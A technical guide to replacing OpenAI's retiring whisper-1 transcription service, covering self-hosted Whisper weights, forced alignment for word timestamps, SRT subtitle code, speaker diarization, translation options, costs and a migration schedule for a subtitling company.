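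OpenAI's sample code for correcting the spelling of a transcript uses GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January. Developers who copied the code have to replace GPT-4.1 by then, six weeks before the deadline for replacing the speech model.

### The hosted service ends, but Whisper's weights remain

The shutdown covers only whisper-1, the service in which OpenAI runs the Whisper model on its own computers. The model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced, remain a separate release, which OpenAI published in 2022 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. endoflife.date gives February 2027 as the end of "Whisper", but its list includes only what is available through OpenAI's API.

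OpenAI could stop hosting the Whisper download, but it can't disable the copies that people already have. A company that depends on Whisper should therefore keep its own copies of the weights and the matching version of the software.

Users will not be able to keep running the gpt-4o models once OpenAI withdraws them. When the models came out in 2025, OpenAI did not plan to release their weights, which BusinessGhana's *OpenAI upgrades its transcription and voice generating AI models* called "a break from tradition".

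For whisper-1 users, running the weights is the closest thing to a direct replacement. The version called large-v2 matches the hosted model, and OpenAI's free software writes subtitle files directly:

```
whisper lesson.mp4 --model large-v2 --language en
    --word_timestamps True --output_format srt
```

The command, which goes on one line, also reports the three warning signs for each segment if the user asks for JSON. The large model needs a graphics card with about 10 GB of memory. A company without one can rent a card by the hour or use another firm's hosted Whisper, although accuracy differs between hosts.

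But the company also keeps Whisper's faults, above all its tendency to generate false text during silence and music. It gives up GPT-Transcribe's accuracy gains and has to keep a server running.

### Word timestamps

OpenAI has no replacement for whisper-1's word timestamps. Until February, it documents word timestamps only for whisper-1, and it doesn't suggest a tool for adding them to GPT-Transcribe's output.

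Another program can add word timestamps by forced alignment. The transcript is already known, so the program only has to work out when each word was spoken. It splits the audio into short frames, often 20 ms long, and a small speech model estimates the probability of each letter in each frame. The program then chooses the boundaries that give the highest product of these probabilities while keeping the letters in order.

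Take the word "no" spread over four frames, with invented probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fits "n" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fits "o" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If "o" starts at frame 2, the product is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.19. If it starts at frame 3, the product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it starts at frame 4, the product is 0.11. The product for frame 3 is the largest, so the "o" begins 40 ms into the word. The same search over a whole recording gives the start and end of every word.

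Free tools such as the Montreal Forced Aligner and WhisperX do this on an ordinary computer or a single graphics card, so the only fee is GPT-Transcribe's 27 cents an hour. But alignment has several weaknesses:

- The program finds a place for every word it receives, including words that nobody said.
- If the transcript lacks a sentence, the words on either side may stretch to fill the gap.
- Many alignment models know only letters. "15" or "$40" may get no time at all unless the developer spells it out first and restores the figures afterwards.
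- Each language needs a suitable model.

The first weakness is also useful because a word that matches its section of audio poorly gets a low score, so a person can check the lowest-scoring words first. This partly makes up for the missing confidence scores, though a wrong word that sounds right will still score well.

Two shortcuts for getting timestamps are unreliable. The arrival time of a delta from GPT-Live-Transcribe can't serve as a timestamp, because the delay between speech and text varies. A general-purpose language model that accepts audio can write timestamps when asked, but nothing ensures that they match the audio. In December 2025, Cheng_Wang reported in *Gemini API SRT Transcription Suddenly Broken* that subtitle times from two of Google's Gemini models had become "wildly inaccurate" overnight, with the same models and prompt. That is one user's report, but a company with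 a publishing schedule would have no way to fix such a fault.

Switching to Microsoft AI's MAI-Transcribe-2 may be simpler, because it returns word timestamps and speaker labels in one request. It also has a "clean" style that leaves out fillers such as "um", which suits subtitles. Its introductory price ends two months before OpenAI shuts down its older models.

### Subtitle files

Once every word has a time, a subtitle file is easy to make. The SRT format is plain text. Each subtitle has a number, a start and end time, and one or two lines of words, followed by a blank line. This code makes one from a list of words with times in seconds:

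```python
import textwrap

def stamp(seconds):
    ms = round(seconds * 1000)
    h, ms = divmod(ms, 3_600_000)
    m, ms = divmod(ms, 60_000)
    s, ms = divmod(ms, 1000)
    return f"{h:02}:{m:02}:{s:02},{ms:03}"

def join(words):
    return " ".join(w["word"].strip() for w in words)

def srt(words, width=42, pause=0.7):
    cues = []
    for w in words:
        cue = cues[-1] if cues else []
        lines = textwrap.wrap(join(cue + [w]), width)
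        if (not cue or len(lines) > 2
                or w["start"] - cue[-1]["end"] > pause):
            cues.append([w])
        else:
            cue.append(w)
    return "\n".join(
        f"{n}\n{stamp(c[0]['start'])} --> {stamp(c[-1]['end'])}\n"
        f"{textwrap.fill(join(c), width)}\n"
        for n, c in enumerate(cues, 1)
    )
```

It starts a new subtitle after a pause of 0.7 seconds, or when the text would no longer fit on two lines of 42 characters each. The result is usable but basic, since a good subtitler also breaks lines at the ends of phrases and keeps short subtitles on screen long enough to read. The other common format, VTT, needs the line `WEBVTT` at the top and a full stop instead of the comma in each timestamp.

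### Speaker labels

OpenAI's diarization model returns a start time, an end time and a speaker for each segment of a recording. Developers can supply up to four voice samples of 2 to 10 seconds so that it labels speakers with names instead of letters. After February, none of OpenAI's file transcription models will do this.

The usual substitute is Pyannote, an open-source toolkit that works on the sound alone. It finds the stretches of speech, turns each into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and groups similar lists. A program then assigns each word to whoever was speaking at its midpoint. If speaker A stops at 4.2 seconds and "Leeds" lasts from 4.0 to 4.3, the midpoint is 4.15, so the word is assigned to A.

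This method needs word timestamps, so a developer who uses GPT-Transcribe has to run an aligner first. The Whisper weights already provide them. One developer on OpenAI's forum combines Whisper with Pyannote in a tool that keeps a record of what happened in tabletop role-playing games, which are a hard test because several people are talking around one table.

Mistakes are most likely when people talk over each other, when two voices sound alike, or when someone says only "yes". The method should work well for the oral history project, where two people take turns speaking in a quiet room. The project team would have to choose between doing the extra programming and using Microsoft's model, which does everything in one step but requires sending confidential interviews to a different company.

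Phone systems often record the caller and the agent on separate channels, so the company doesn't need to group the voices by speaker. It can transcribe each channel as its own file, which costs a total of $0.54 per hour of call because OpenAI also charges for silence. The company still needs word timestamps to put the two sides of the conversation in order.

### Translating a finished recording

Translation is the only one of the four functions for which OpenAI offers a dedicated replacement, and the replacement is an awkward fit. The old endpoint takes a file and returns English text or subtitles. The new one, which OpenAI describes in *Realtime translation*, is for live interpreting and translates a stream of speech into spoken audio with accompanying text.

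To translate a finished video this way, a program has to:

1. Open a session at `/v1/realtime/translations` and set the output language to English.
2. Convert the soundtrack to 24,000 samples a second and send it in small pieces, including the silences.
3. Collect the pieces of translated text as they arrive, and ignore the audio if nobody needs it.
4. Send `session.close` at the end, and wait for `session.closed` before disconnecting. Otherwise the last sentences may be lost.

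OpenAI charges $0.034 a minute for the model, according to *gpt-realtime-translate*, or $204 for 100 hours. The dictation app Spokenly lists Whisper-1 at $0.006 a minute, or $36 for 100 hours. OpenAI designed the session for live speech, so it is safest to allow an hour to process each hour of video. New paying accounts can send 50 minutes of audio per minute, enough to process 50 videos at once at normal speed.

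The new model's one advantage is that it can translate into 13 languages, as OpenAI announced in May, while the old endpoint produces only English. Each output language needs its own session, charged at full price.

For finished recordings, it is usually better to transcribe with GPT-Transcribe and have a text model translate the result. Transcription costs $27 for 100 hours, and an editor can check the transcript before translation. If the transcript is already in timed subtitles, the translations can keep the same times, but the text model should get several subtitles at once because word order differs between languages. However, misheard words carry over into the translation, so if the transcript has "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the French version will too.

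The Whisper weights can also translate speech into English if the user adds `--task translate`. This works with the large models but not with the faster "turbo" version, which returns text in the original language.

### How developers have reacted

There is little on record about how developers reacted to the shutdown. A list of transcription threads on OpenAI's forum that runs to mid-October contains no title about it. One developer there asked when GPT-Live-Transcribe would be available through the API in the EU, so European customers may want to try it on their own account before they build on it. One reply in the forum's launch thread for the new models was cheerful about having "so many GB to re-transcribe", but that was a month before the shutdown notice.

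The clearest complaint concerns Microsoft's Azure, which sets its own retirement dates. In *gpt-4o-transcribe being retired end of February* (2026), a customer objected to losing the model that month because Whisper, the alternative on offer, had given worse transcripts. Azure's Whisper service has a separate schedule. A third-party tracker's entry, *whisper*, lists a deprecation date of "no earlier than" 28 February 2026 and no retirement date. OpenAI's deadline may not apply to Azure customers, who can find the current dates in Microsoft's own list.

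### A plan for the subtitling company

If the company with the training videos subtitles 40 hours a month, it pays $14.40 for whisper-1. GPT-Transcribe would cost $10.80 and MAI-Transcribe-2 $4.00 at its current price. The savings wouldn't pay for an hour of a developer's time, so the company should choose by the quality of the subtitles and the work each option takes.

| Date | Work |
| --- | --- |
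| By 11 December 2026 | Search all programs and settings for the old model names. Ask suppliers of video software which model they use. |
| By 18 December | Run 20 typical videos through whisper-1 and save the subtitle files and word times. Download large-v2 and check that it can subtitle the same videos. |
| 4–15 January 2027 | Build the new process: GPT-Transcribe, then an aligner, then the SRT code. Get Microsoft's price for 2027. Replace GPT-4.1 by the 14th if it corrects the transcripts. |
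| 18–29 January | Compare the results on the 20 videos. Count wrong product names, and mark the true start of 100 subtitles by hand to see how far off the times are. |
| 1 February | Use the new process for all new videos, with whisper-1 running alongside it. |
| 12 February | Switch whisper-1 off in the company's own settings. |
| 26 February | OpenAI shuts whisper-1 down. |

Switching off the old model two weeks early shows whether some forgotten program still depends on it, while it can still be turned back on. The company decides on 29 January. If the aligned subtitles are late or missing words by then, it should run large-v2 on its own computer from 1 February, which will produce nearly the same subtitles as before, and keep improving the new process without a deadline.
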